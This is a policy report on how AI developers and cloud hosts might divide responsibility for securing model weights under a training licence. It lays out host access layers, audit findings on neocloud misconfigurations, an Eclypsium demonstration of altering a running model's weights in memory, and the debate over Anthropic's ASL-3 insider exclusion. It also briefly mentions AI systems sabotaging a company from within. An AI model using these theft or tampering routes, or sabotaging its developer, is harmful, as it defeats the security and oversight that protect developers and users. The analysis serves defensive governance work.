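# Dividing responsibility for model weight security between AI developers and cloud hosts in licensing

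## Why a training licence has to deal with the host

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They encode the model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies often train the most capable models, known as frontier models, on computers that belong to someone else. Protecting the weights then falls to both the developer, which trains the model, and the host, which owns or operates the computers or the building that houses them.

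No country or international organisation currently requires a licence for a training run. If one did, a licensing body would review each application before the run began, and its reviewers would want to know how the applicant planned to protect the weights from theft. A developer that rents its machines relies on the cloud host for part of that protection.

### Why anyone would steal weights

The weights are the product of everything expensive in building a model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of their day. To match such a model from scratch, a company needs the chips, the data and the research. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power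 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, from the weights.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that offers a model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and nobody can recall the copy. By RAND's count, a leading model has leaked beyond recovery at least once and perhaps twice: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. These cases show that a leak is permanent, but they are little evidence of how well hosts perform because, by most accounts, both models got out through people who had legitimate access.

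RAND also had a practical reason for concentrating on weights. An engineer can steal an architecture by memorising it, and many staff need to know it. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and few people need to read all of them directly. A thief therefore has to move a very large file, over a network or on a physical disk, and defenders can watch for that. In a hosted run, the host owns much of the network and many of the disks. Yet RAND addressed its recommendations to AI organisations and left aside what governments and others might do.

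RAND grades defences on five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attacker they would probably stop. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 is enough against criminal syndicates and most disloyal insiders. SL4 holds against the routine operations of the most capable state agencies, and SL5 against their top-priority operations. The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, averaged their estimates of what each class of attacker could do, and describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum. The scale is still convenient for a licensing body, which could set a level for each run and hold every company involved to it. That has to include the host, because a run is not at SL4 if a criminal gang could bribe a technician there, even if the developer has SL4 defences in its own offices.

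### What a weight security plan would contain

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, is the closest published sketch of such a review. In the strictest of its four options, Congress would create a regulator for developers of high-risk models. A developer would register its model and assess its own security, and the regulator would assign it to a risk tier. The developer would then submit a security plan for review, approval and inspection. Audits, quarterly risk reports and government attempts to break in would follow, and the regulator could suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest for security and most burdensome for industry. The three looser options are a certificate for developers that sell to the federal government, an industry-run certification scheme, and self-regulation with government help.

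Their regime is illustrative, and a training licence would go a step further by making approval a condition of starting the run. There is no official template for the plan. A reviewer would probably need at least the following from it:

- the location of every copy of the weights, including the checkpoints, which are the intermediate copies that a long run saves so that it can restart after a fault;
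- the attackers that the defences must withstand, perhaps stated as a RAND level;
- the people, accounts and programs that can read the weights or move them;
- the controls that stand in the way of theft, and the company that operates each one;
- the evidence that each control works;
- the steps that each company will take, and whom it will tell, if a control fails during the run.

A control here is a single security safeguard that a licensing body can assign to someone and check, such as a locked server cage or a rule that two people must approve any export of the weights. Cloud companies already divide security duties with their customers in a published statement called a shared-responsibility model.

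The plan runs into difficulty when a developer rents its computers. Suppose Developer A wants to train a model on 100,000 chips rented from Host B, which also builds its own models, and to store copies of the weights with Host C, one of the largest general cloud companies. Developer A can describe its own staff, code and passwords in as much detail as a reviewer wants. But it does not control who enters Host B's machine halls, who replaces a failed disk there, or what happens to the disk afterwards. On these matters, it can repeat what Host B has told it or point to a contract. Whether a reviewer should accept either depends partly on how much of the security Host B controls, which varies with how the developer obtains its computers.

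### How developers obtain computers

There are five main arrangements, and a single run can combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Who runs the building | Who owns the servers | Who administers the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Rented space in another firm's building | Host | Developer | Developer |
| Bare metal | Host | Host | Developer |
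| Hyperscaler services | Host | Host | Developer within its virtual machines; host beneath them |
| Parent company that is both developer and host | Same group | Same group | Same group |

With rented space, the host supplies power, cooling and guards, and the developer brings its own machines. Bare metal means whole physical servers without the host's virtualisation software, which lets a cloud company divide one machine among several customers. Developer A rents bare metal from Host B. Bare metal is typical of the neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The hyperscalers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, sell bare metal too, but they also offer virtual machines, storage and ready-made training tools, for which they supply more of the software. The host column can also leave out another company, since a neocloud may lease its data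 halls from a property firm.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most advanced AI research took place at hyperscalers or in partnership with them, but it does not give the share of each arrangement. OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with both Amazon and Google, while Meta mainly supplied its own computing. Partnerships with hyperscalers and combined companies were therefore the usual arrangements in early 2024. The proportions may have changed by late 2026, after nearly three years of heavy building and leasing, so a licensing body should not design its forms around one arrangement and can instead require each applicant to declare its own.

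Licences need particular care when the same company is both developer and host. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to avoid a host's duties by classing its computing as internal, or by failing to list itself as a customer. The same reasoning applies to a licence. A developer that owns its data centres still has to guard the doors and wipe the disks, and the plan should name the division responsible for doing so.

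### The host as securer

Heim and colleagues made the fullest early case for giving hosts, which they call compute providers, legal duties of their own. They propose four roles for hosts to supplement the regulation of developers. As a *securer*, a host protects a customer's model, data and trade secrets, both physically and digitally. As a *record keeper*, it keeps high-level information about who used how much computing. As a *verifier*, it checks customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a developer has reported a run above a legal threshold. As an *enforcer*, it limits or withdraws computing from customers that break the rules, such as those without a required licence.

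The proposal has precedents in airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding on a government's behalf, and in banks, which do similar work to combat money laundering. Heim and colleagues also argue that hosts could do much of what is proposed with information they already hold. Hosts could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and to estimate how much computing the run used. To learn finer details, such as which data went into the training, hosts would need direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated even while in use, will one day let customers prove such details without exposing anything else.

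The host is responsible for weight security in its role as securer. Its other three roles, record keeping, verification and enforcement, matter here only where they affect that security. They can weaken it, because they all require the host to know more about the customer's work or to have more power over it, while a host that could itself be a route for theft should see as little as possible. Heim and colleagues limit the conflict by relying on non-confidential information wherever they can, and usage totals do not expose any weights. But if a regulator wanted a host to inspect the contents of a run, the host would need access that a weight security plan ought to prevent.

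Heim and colleagues' case study for the proposal was Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. Under that order, the US government had begun to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record keeping to domestic customers and add verification and enforcement. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The case for the securer role still holds, because it depends on who controls the machines and not on any particular order.

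### Where the law stands

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. One of the order's aims, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. A review before release comes late for this purpose, because by then the weights have been on the host's machines for the whole training run. The details were also hard to judge from outside, since in September 2026 a coalition was still urging the White House to publish the review framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

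The closest thing to a common standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment, and are meant to keep it from breaking into computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

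The accord is voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, notes that it came with no penalties or timetable. A White House statement in December set deadlines, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

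The December statement names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Of the three hyperscalers that rent computing to most of the market, only Google is on the list. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch at which the others agreed the text, but Stan reports that neither company signed. No specialist neocloud is on the list either. Google also trains frontier models, and the measures apply to companies as developers of models. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). That is clear enough when a company uses its own machines, but it does not settle who is responsible if a technician at Host B steals a disk that holds Developer A's weights.

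Proposals for binding law go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) outlines possible American legislation. The November outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI as a whole. The speed limits and the pacing come closest to a training licence because they concern the development of models as well as their release.

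Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* addresses weight security more directly. It compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for compulsory third-party testing, with a government power to block a model's deployment. It also calls for strong security standards to protect model weights, with regular attempts to break through them, and places the duty on "AI companies that develop advanced AI models". A law in those words would clearly cover Developer A. It would cover Host B only because Host B also builds models, and perhaps only for Host B's own weights. If Host C builds no models, it would have no duty under that law to protect the copies it stores.

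## Map who can reach the weights at each layer

Before a licensing body can decide which company is responsible for a safeguard, its reviewers need to know which companies can access the weights. Cloud companies partly answer this in their shared-responsibility models, but they wrote those documents for every kind of customer, and the documents barely cover some of the equipment in a training cluster.

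### What the cloud companies publish

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. If a customer rents a virtual machine, AWS secures the building, hardware, host operating system and virtualisation software. The customer runs the operating system inside the virtual machine, installs its security updates and sets its firewall. If the customer uses a managed service such as S3, Amazon's storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform. The customer still manages its data, chooses encryption options and decides which accounts can open the files.

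Google Cloud also takes on more of the security work as customers buy more finished services, while a customer that rents basic computing does most of it. At every level, Google secures the underlying network and infrastructure, and customers are responsible for their data and for the rules on who has access. Microsoft's customers are always responsible for their data, endpoints (the devices that people connect from), accounts and access management. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, quotes Microsoft as taking responsibility for "physical hosts, networks, and data centers". Weights are data under all three schemes, so a developer stays responsible for them even when they are stored on a disk that only the host's staff can touch.

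None of the three companies lists bare metal or rented space as a separate category, but the same pattern applies to both. On bare metal, the developer is also responsible for the server's main operating system, and in rented space it is responsible for the hardware too. Microsoft says that a company with its own data centre owns "the whole stack".

All of this is guidance for customers. Microsoft said its paper was meant to make the boundary clear to "potential Azure customers". The enforceable duties are in the contract, and two companies that agree on a cluster of 100,000 chips have probably negotiated their own terms. A reviewer should ask for the contract's security clauses and use the published model only to help interpret them.

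The guidance also has gaps for training clusters. It assigns duties, but a reviewer can learn little about access from them. For example, AWS is responsible for its hardware, but a customer can't tell from this how many AWS technicians can pull a disk. None of the three companies separately addresses the small computers that manage servers, the processors on network cards or the network that joins the chips. Microsoft has a passage on AI, but it is about customers who use finished AI services, so it covers problems such as malicious prompts.

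Google Cloud also concedes that duties in incident management "aren't easily defined", although customers often need the provider's help to investigate. It says customers find it difficult to keep up with new vulnerabilities and advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay hidden for long periods), and to keep track of who is responsible for dealing with them. RAND had such intruders in mind for SL4 and SL5.

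### One day in the example run

Developer A's training run, a hypothetical case with invented numbers, shows where these gaps matter. Developer A trains a model on Host B's 100,000 chips. The model has two trillion weights of two bytes each, or 4 terabytes in total. Each working copy is spread across 500 chips, so the cluster runs 200 copies in parallel. Each copy trains on a different share of the data, and the cluster combines their results throughout the run.

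The scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, picks the servers. The training code then loads the latest checkpoint from storage into the chips' memory, where the weights are readable unless the hardware encrypts data in use. Each chip holds only 8 gigabytes of the weights, so a server with eight chips holds less than 2 per cent of a copy, and the memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A technician who walks out with one server therefore gets almost nothing from its chips, but an intruder who controls the software on the 500 chips that together hold the weights can copy the whole model.

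While the chips work, they exchange results and often pieces of the weights over the network fabric, the fast network that joins the servers. InfiniBand is a common fabric for training. Its security keys control which devices may take part, but they "don't encrypt data", according to its maker, NVIDIA. Anyone who can copy the traffic can therefore read it unless the developer adds its own encryption. Rebuilding a model from fragments of very fast traffic would still be laborious, and a thief with that much access would probably look for a checkpoint first.

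Suppose the training code writes a checkpoint every hour. A full checkpoint includes the extra data needed to resume training and, at 14 bytes per weight, takes up 28 terabytes. A thief could discard the extra data and send the remaining 4 terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in a little under an hour. RAND's point that defenders can watch for such a large transfer holds at the outer edge of the network, but inside the cluster the stolen copy would be a seventh of the size of an hourly checkpoint and much harder to notice. Checkpoints are also complete and stay in one place, on storage servers that Host B runs.

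At night, a program copies one checkpoint to Host C, the hyperscaler that keeps the backups. The file crosses both companies' networks and perhaps a telecoms carrier's. If Developer A encrypts the file first and keeps the key, Host C can delete the file but can't read it. If Host C encrypts the file and holds the key, its systems can also decrypt it. That arrangement is more convenient, but it gives Host C's staff and software a possible route to the weights.

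Parts fail constantly in a cluster of this size, so Host B's technicians replace servers and disks. A failed storage disk may still contain fragments of checkpoints. A replacement server that Host B moves into Developer A's cluster could also contain an attacker's code. In 2019 Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for hardware and firmware, found that an attacker could plant code in a server's management controller that could survive both a reinstalled operating system and a change of tenant.

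Disposal comes last. Host B or a contractor wipes or shreds the old disks, and Developer A perhaps receives a certificate of destruction.

### Who can read, alter or block the weights

Host B can use firmware and server management controllers to reach a server without going through the operating system that Developer A administers. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and runs its basic functions. A server management controller is a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that lets the host switch the machine on and off, install software and check for faults. These controllers, together with the networks and accounts the host uses for this work, form the management plane. NVIDIA warns that the controllers often run outside normal security monitoring. An attacker who takes one over gains lasting access to every system it controls, and the owner may find the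 intrusion hard or impossible to detect.

Many modern network cards also contain a full computer. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published by the research company SemiAnalysis, describes NVIDIA's version, which has its own processor cores, memory and operating system. Cloud companies use it to keep tenants separate. By default, it trusts the server's administrator, who on bare metal is usually the tenant. If the host leaves the default in place, a tenant may be able to change the device that is meant to contain it, and reinstalling the server's software does not undo the change. NVIDIA offers a stricter setting that prevents this, but the host has to choose it.

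The fabric also has a central point of control, a program called the subnet manager, which decides which machines belong to which partition. NVIDIA compares partitions to the virtual networks that separate users on ordinary office equipment. Whoever runs the subnet manager could admit another machine to Developer A's partition. For bare metal clouds, NVIDIA supplies a profile that turns on the full set of protective keys and doesn't rely on software that a tenant could bypass.

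The table shows who has a technical route to the weights in the example run, assuming Developer A has taken no special precautions, such as encryption in use. Some of the routes would take considerable skill.

| Layer | Who runs it | Read | Alter | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Host B, its contractors and perhaps a landlord | Yes, by removing disks with unencrypted checkpoints | Yes, by fitting tampered parts | Yes, by disconnecting or removing equipment |
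| Power and cooling | Host B and its suppliers | No practical route | Only by causing faults | Yes, by stopping the run |
| Firmware | Manufacturers write it and Host B installs it | Yes, with malicious firmware | Yes, with malicious firmware | Yes |
| Server management controller | Host B | Yes, by starting the server with other software or planting code | Yes, by the same means | Yes, by switching servers off |
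| Network card processor | Host B, and the tenant too under the default setting | Yes, for unencrypted traffic through the card | Yes, for the same traffic | Yes |
| Network fabric | Host B | Pieces in transit | Pieces in transit | Yes |
| Virtualisation | Nobody at Host B; Host C for its virtual machines | Yes at Host C, if a virtual machine has the weights in memory | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
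| Storage | Host B for checkpoints, Host C for backups | Yes, unless Developer A encrypts the files and keeps the keys | Yes, by damaging or replacing files | Yes, by deleting them |
| Scheduler | Developer A | Yes, by starting a job that opens a checkpoint | Yes | Yes, by cancelling jobs |
| Training code | Developer A, with software from outside authors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keys | Developer A, or a host that provides the key service | Yes, with a copy of the encrypted files | Yes, with permission to write to storage | Yes, by destroying the keys |

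Host B has a part in seven of the eleven rows, even though bare metal gives Developer A the operating system. In rented space, the management controllers, network cards, fabric and storage would normally pass to the developer, and Host B would keep little beyond the building and its power. If Developer A trained on virtual machines, the host would gain the virtualisation layer and could read the memory of every machine in the run. The host may also run the scheduler in a cluster that it manages for the customer.

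A reviewer could ask the applicant to complete the same table for each site, giving job titles and numbers of people instead of company names. "Host B" might mean four engineers with access to the management plane or four hundred, and might include a repair contractor in another country. The applicant would need to ask the host for some of these answers, so the table would also show which parts of the plan depend on what the host reports.

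### What SemiAnalysis found in rented clusters

SemiAnalysis rates AI clouds, and its tests show how well some hosts run these layers. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and looked more lightly at many others. Each full test began with a security audit that took a few minutes, then performance tests that took a few hours, then reliability tests, with simulated hardware failures, that took a few days. The testers used ordinary customer accounts on at least four servers per cluster. One of their tools compared the installed software with the oldest versions free of known flaws. They also interviewed customers and providers about what they couldn't see from those accounts.

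During those months the work grew from version checks into full security audits. The testers relied on their own experience, AI models and public descriptions of flaws, some more than three years old, and invented no new attacks.

On one cluster, a single tenant could see 532 machine names and endpoints on the InfiniBand fabric, and the names revealed other customers. The provider had created a separate partition but left the default one active. The testers stopped there and told the provider how to correct the problem. An intruder could use the names to map the cluster, though seeing them does not give access to the weights. This finding may be older than the others, because Nanos and colleagues include it in their account of the 2026 tests but date one test with visible endpoints to November 2025.

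A fault on another cluster is more directly relevant to theft. One of the provider's keys gave root access (full administrative control) to every server, with no password required. The provider confirmed that this was its normal configuration. Anyone who stole that key, or any employee who misused it, could have read whatever the servers could read, including checkpoints. The cluster was also partitioned incorrectly, so the testers could see 80 machines although they had rented four. The provider blamed part of the trouble on rushing to hand over the cluster before setup was finished. This matters for a review because a developer waiting for 100,000 chips will also be in a hurry.

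In the worst case, the testers ran code across the boundary between two tenant accounts, both of which they owned. The provider had put several customers on the same servers and let them share the central components of Kubernetes, a program that manages work across many machines. The software was more than two years out of date, the provider had not enforced its network rules correctly, and a component that should have been private was reachable from the internet on every server. The testers built their demonstration in an afternoon, but had to follow up several times over a few months before the provider fixed the problem.

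vCluster made the software that separated those tenants, and its *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) gives the same account. It says the provider had chosen a mode with shared servers, which vCluster's documentation advises against when customers need strong separation. vCluster has an interest in this account because it sells the safer alternative and has a reputation to protect. It also reports that CoreWeave, a large neocloud, once relied on similar separation and needed years to build a replacement. If so, the mistake is not limited to small or careless hosts.

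Several other faults exposed information about customers or weakened the barriers between them:

- One provider's monitoring dashboard used a key that could fetch logs and measurements for every tenant, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The data included chip usage, project names and how full each directory was.
- At least one provider, out of only a handful that the testers had checked for this, had left a server from which a tenant could reach the processor on the network card.
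- At several providers, a flaw that became public in 2025 let the testers break out of a container, a package that isolates a program, and take control of the virtual machine around it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

Microsoft Azure, a hyperscaler, passed four version checks, all of which an unnamed lower-rated provider failed. Yet Nanos and colleagues found very different results in two of Azure's own environments. Azure's Kubernetes service passed the checks on two pieces of container software, but an NVIDIA driver was below the minimum version in the tested setup, which used Kubernetes and Slurm, a common scheduler. This matters for licensing because a good result for a company, or even for one of its services, may not apply to the cluster that will carry the run.

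A licensing body shouldn't turn these findings into a failure rate for hosts. Nanos and colleagues don't say how many providers had each fault or name those with the worst faults. The sample of 25 is also small compared with the market. The previous November, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 providers and tracked 209. The providers supplied the clusters and knew that testers were coming, which could have made the results look better, because they had time to prepare, or worse, if they handed over unfinished clusters. A reviewer also can't learn much about guards, staff vetting or what happens to old disks from tests run in a customer account.

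Most of the faults were already known, and every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify it. This suggests that the faults were practical to repair, but the hosts' routines are less reassuring. Only a handful of the neoclouds tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the others updated their software monthly or less often. A host that leaves public flaws open would have trouble stopping even the professional criminals of SL2, and closing them all wouldn't show that it could resist a state that exploits undisclosed flaws.

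The largest reservation is that these faults may matter less for frontier developers. Nanos and colleagues say that these developers take bare metal, insist on checking every connection rather than trusting the internal network, and generally give the operator read-only access to their systems. Bare metal removes the danger from other customers on the same server, which lay behind the worst case. Many of the other faults can remain, including open management networks, misconfigured network cards and missing fabric keys. Developer A could remove a provider's root key by installing its own operating system, if the contract allows it and nobody at Host B adds the key back for repairs.

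Read-only access deserves a closer look in any application. It prevents an operator from changing a model or interrupting a job, but stealing weights only requires reading them. The arrangement protects the weights well if Host B's staff can see only temperatures and error counts, but not at all if they can open the directory that holds the checkpoints.

### Changing the weights of a running model

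Theft is the main concern of a weight security plan, but people in several rows of the table could also alter the weights. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced a demonstration of this in October 2026, in partnership with NVIDIA. A Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), describes the results. By changing weights remotely, the researchers raised the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. According to Eclypsium, such an attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

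The attack works because companies check the stored model file before loading it, but the weights then sit in the memory of a live machine. A component with enough privilege can change them there "after the normal verification steps have completed", according to the research report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists firmware, memory controllers and management processors among these components. The easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers.

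Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of equipment and NVIDIA announced a new security platform of its own, so both companies have a commercial interest. An NVIDIA spokesperson said that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route, while Eclypsium maintains that the problem extends beyond NVIDIA's hardware. 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. But the attacker needs a privileged position first, so the demonstration is better evidence of the damage possible after a break-in than of how easily someone could break in.

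The demonstration used finished models that were answering questions. In a training run, the next checkpoint would save the altered weights, and later training might or might not undo the change. An attacker who can write to a chip's memory can often read it too, so the same access may also let them steal the weights. Developer A can reduce the risk by protecting its operating system and drivers, but Host B controls the firmware and the management controllers. A plan that covers only verifying checkpoint files would leave the running machines unchecked, so a reviewer should ask which company will check them, how often, and with what access.

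## Decide whether the host itself counts as a threat

Host B has a technical route to the weights at most layers of the example run. Developer A can either rely on Host B's guards, locks and logs to keep everyone else out, or protect the weights against Host B itself, which means assuming that a thief might one day control those guards, locks and logs. A reviewer needs to know which of the two a plan offers, because the same controls can be strong against outsiders and weak against the host.

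Controls that would obstruct a hacker may not stop the cloud host. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable protections for the weights of its Claude models. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and employees' devices run only approved software. Rules enforced by the cloud platform's own policy tools prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter. These controls would obstruct a hacker who had taken over an employee's laptop. But the approval rule would not stop a host's engineer from reading a server's memory directly, because that involves no access request, and a host that runs the policy tools could presumably change them.

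### Five ways the threat can come from the host

A large host employs thousands of people, and few of them could steal a model on their own. The table separates five cases. RAND did not grade these cases individually, so their levels are inferences from the kinds of attacker each RAND level should stop.

| Case | Access | Level at which a plan must stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest technician | Disks, spare parts and the inside of a few servers | SL3 |
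| Compromised administrator account | The management plane, and through it many servers at once | SL2 for an easy break-in, SL3 for a targeted one |
| Decision by the host's executives | Everything the host's staff can reach, including the logs and cameras that would reveal a theft | SL4 |
| Host that competes with the developer | The same, with the chips and engineers to exploit a stolen model | SL3 |
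| Government that compels the host | The same, with the government's own specialists and perhaps a secrecy order | SL4, or SL5 for a top-priority operation |

The first two cases are ordinary security problems, and an honest host wants to solve them as much as the developer does. The host can search technicians as they leave, send them in pairs, shred disks on site and limit what any one account can do. The passwordless key that the SemiAnalysis testers found is an example of the second case.

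In the other three cases, these measures may fail together, because an executive who can order a theft can also order someone to pause the cameras. RAND counts industrial espionage organisations among the attackers that SL3 should stop, but they normally start outside the target, while a host's leadership starts inside with the keys and the records. That is closer to the access a capable state agency would have to work for, so SL4 seems the right level for a host with no particular reason to steal. A rival host does have a reason, and it has unusually good access for an industrial spy, so a developer that claims SL3 needs to include it in the plan.

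RAND's scale grades states by skill, so it doesn't fully capture the threat from governments, which need very little skill to issue a legal order. A state with modest hacking ability could use a court to get access that it could never get over a network. The reviewer should therefore grade this case by the access the order would give. A national licensing body must also decide whether orders from its own government count as a threat. An international body would find it hard to exempt any government, and would have to look at the law wherever the host has sites, staff or a parent company.

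### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In November 2025, a public argument about Anthropic's security depended on whether a host's staff count as insiders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. At the time, it assigned stricter sets of safeguards to more capable models. Anthropic had activated one set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

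Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the security standard in full. The standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees and states that attack indiscriminately. States that target Anthropic specifically were out of scope, as were about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks on undisclosed flaws.

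On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to this list. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Here, "sophisticated" refers to access rather than skill. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. An engineer who can request an hour on a server that processes model weights is therefore a sophisticated insider.

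Anthropic (2026) describes the amendment as a minor revision and gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threats behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompting technique that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. The threats from automated AI research mostly involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within. Anthropic also judged that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk.

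Six months later, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, challenged the company in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). He pointed out that its promise to withstand corporate espionage teams made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude. Anthropic's weights were in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres, and Microsoft had just become a host too. If a senior executive at one of the three approved a theft, that company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to a server that held the weights. It could alter the entry logs, or redirect traffic so that a new copy of the model started on a different machine. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs in those data centres.

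A server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and Habryka argued that a competent team in possession of the server could extract the weights from its memory. He cited an Anthropic paper that described the protections needed against this, most of which were not standard practice in data centres. Habryka was writing about finished models that answer users' questions, but a training run has the same weakness.

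Habryka guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of stealing the weights, and a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, though he did not consider its security choices especially reckless.

Two people from Anthropic gave slightly different answers. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic had extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, without exception, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later said briefly that the May amendment dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on the policy at Anthropic, said from the start that the amendment dealt with it and that theft backed by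 a host's executives was out of scope. He also doubted that hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such theft while AI was anywhere near its current abilities.

So the two sides needed to agree on whether "insider" included the host's staff, because that determined whether Anthropic's promise covered them. If the staff are insiders, those with lasting access to the servers are sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic had not promised to protect against. If they are outsiders, a team of them acting for their employer is a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against.

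To support his reading, Karnofsky cited the definition used by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which counts contractors, vendors and repair workers as possible insiders. He also found that RAND's report on securing weights describes insider threats as "e.g., company employees", which implies that there are others, although he conceded that the report discusses only employees almost everywhere else. Habryka reported that he had asked five to fifteen people, many with some security background, and that none read the policy Karnofsky's way. He said readers expected the excluded group to be 50 to 100 people, whereas Karnofsky's reading would make it 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in the group, and that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights.

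Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and its reasons for the change concerned a small number of employees. The standard dealt with partners separately, requiring them to have equivalent controls, including "insider threat protections" of their own. Anthropic also listed attacks on cloud providers among the routes a thief might take. It treated a host as a possible victim with its own insiders to manage, and none of these provisions covers a host that itself decides to steal the weights.

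Karnofsky later partly revised his position. He said he had associated sophisticated insiders with people who had *authorised* access to the weights. Even after asking around, he did not know why the policy referred to access to *systems*. He now thought that part ​ners' employees who had access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights were in scope after all, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He called this his impression and said he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought the claim was unlikely to be true.

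Neither side could settle whether the theft would work. One participant described AWS's Nitro System, hardware that AWS says gives its own staff no way to reach customer data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Both points can be true, since a design that stops an administrator from logging in may not stop a laboratory from probing the chips. Getting further would require examining the actual servers and contract, which a licensing body could do but members of the public can't.

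### What Anthropic's policy says now

Habryka had suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major hosts, use a different word from "insider", or at least define the term. Anthropic did none of these when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The rewrite removed the detailed ASL-3 standard, and Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, does not define "insider". Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, so it still matters whether a host counts as an insider.

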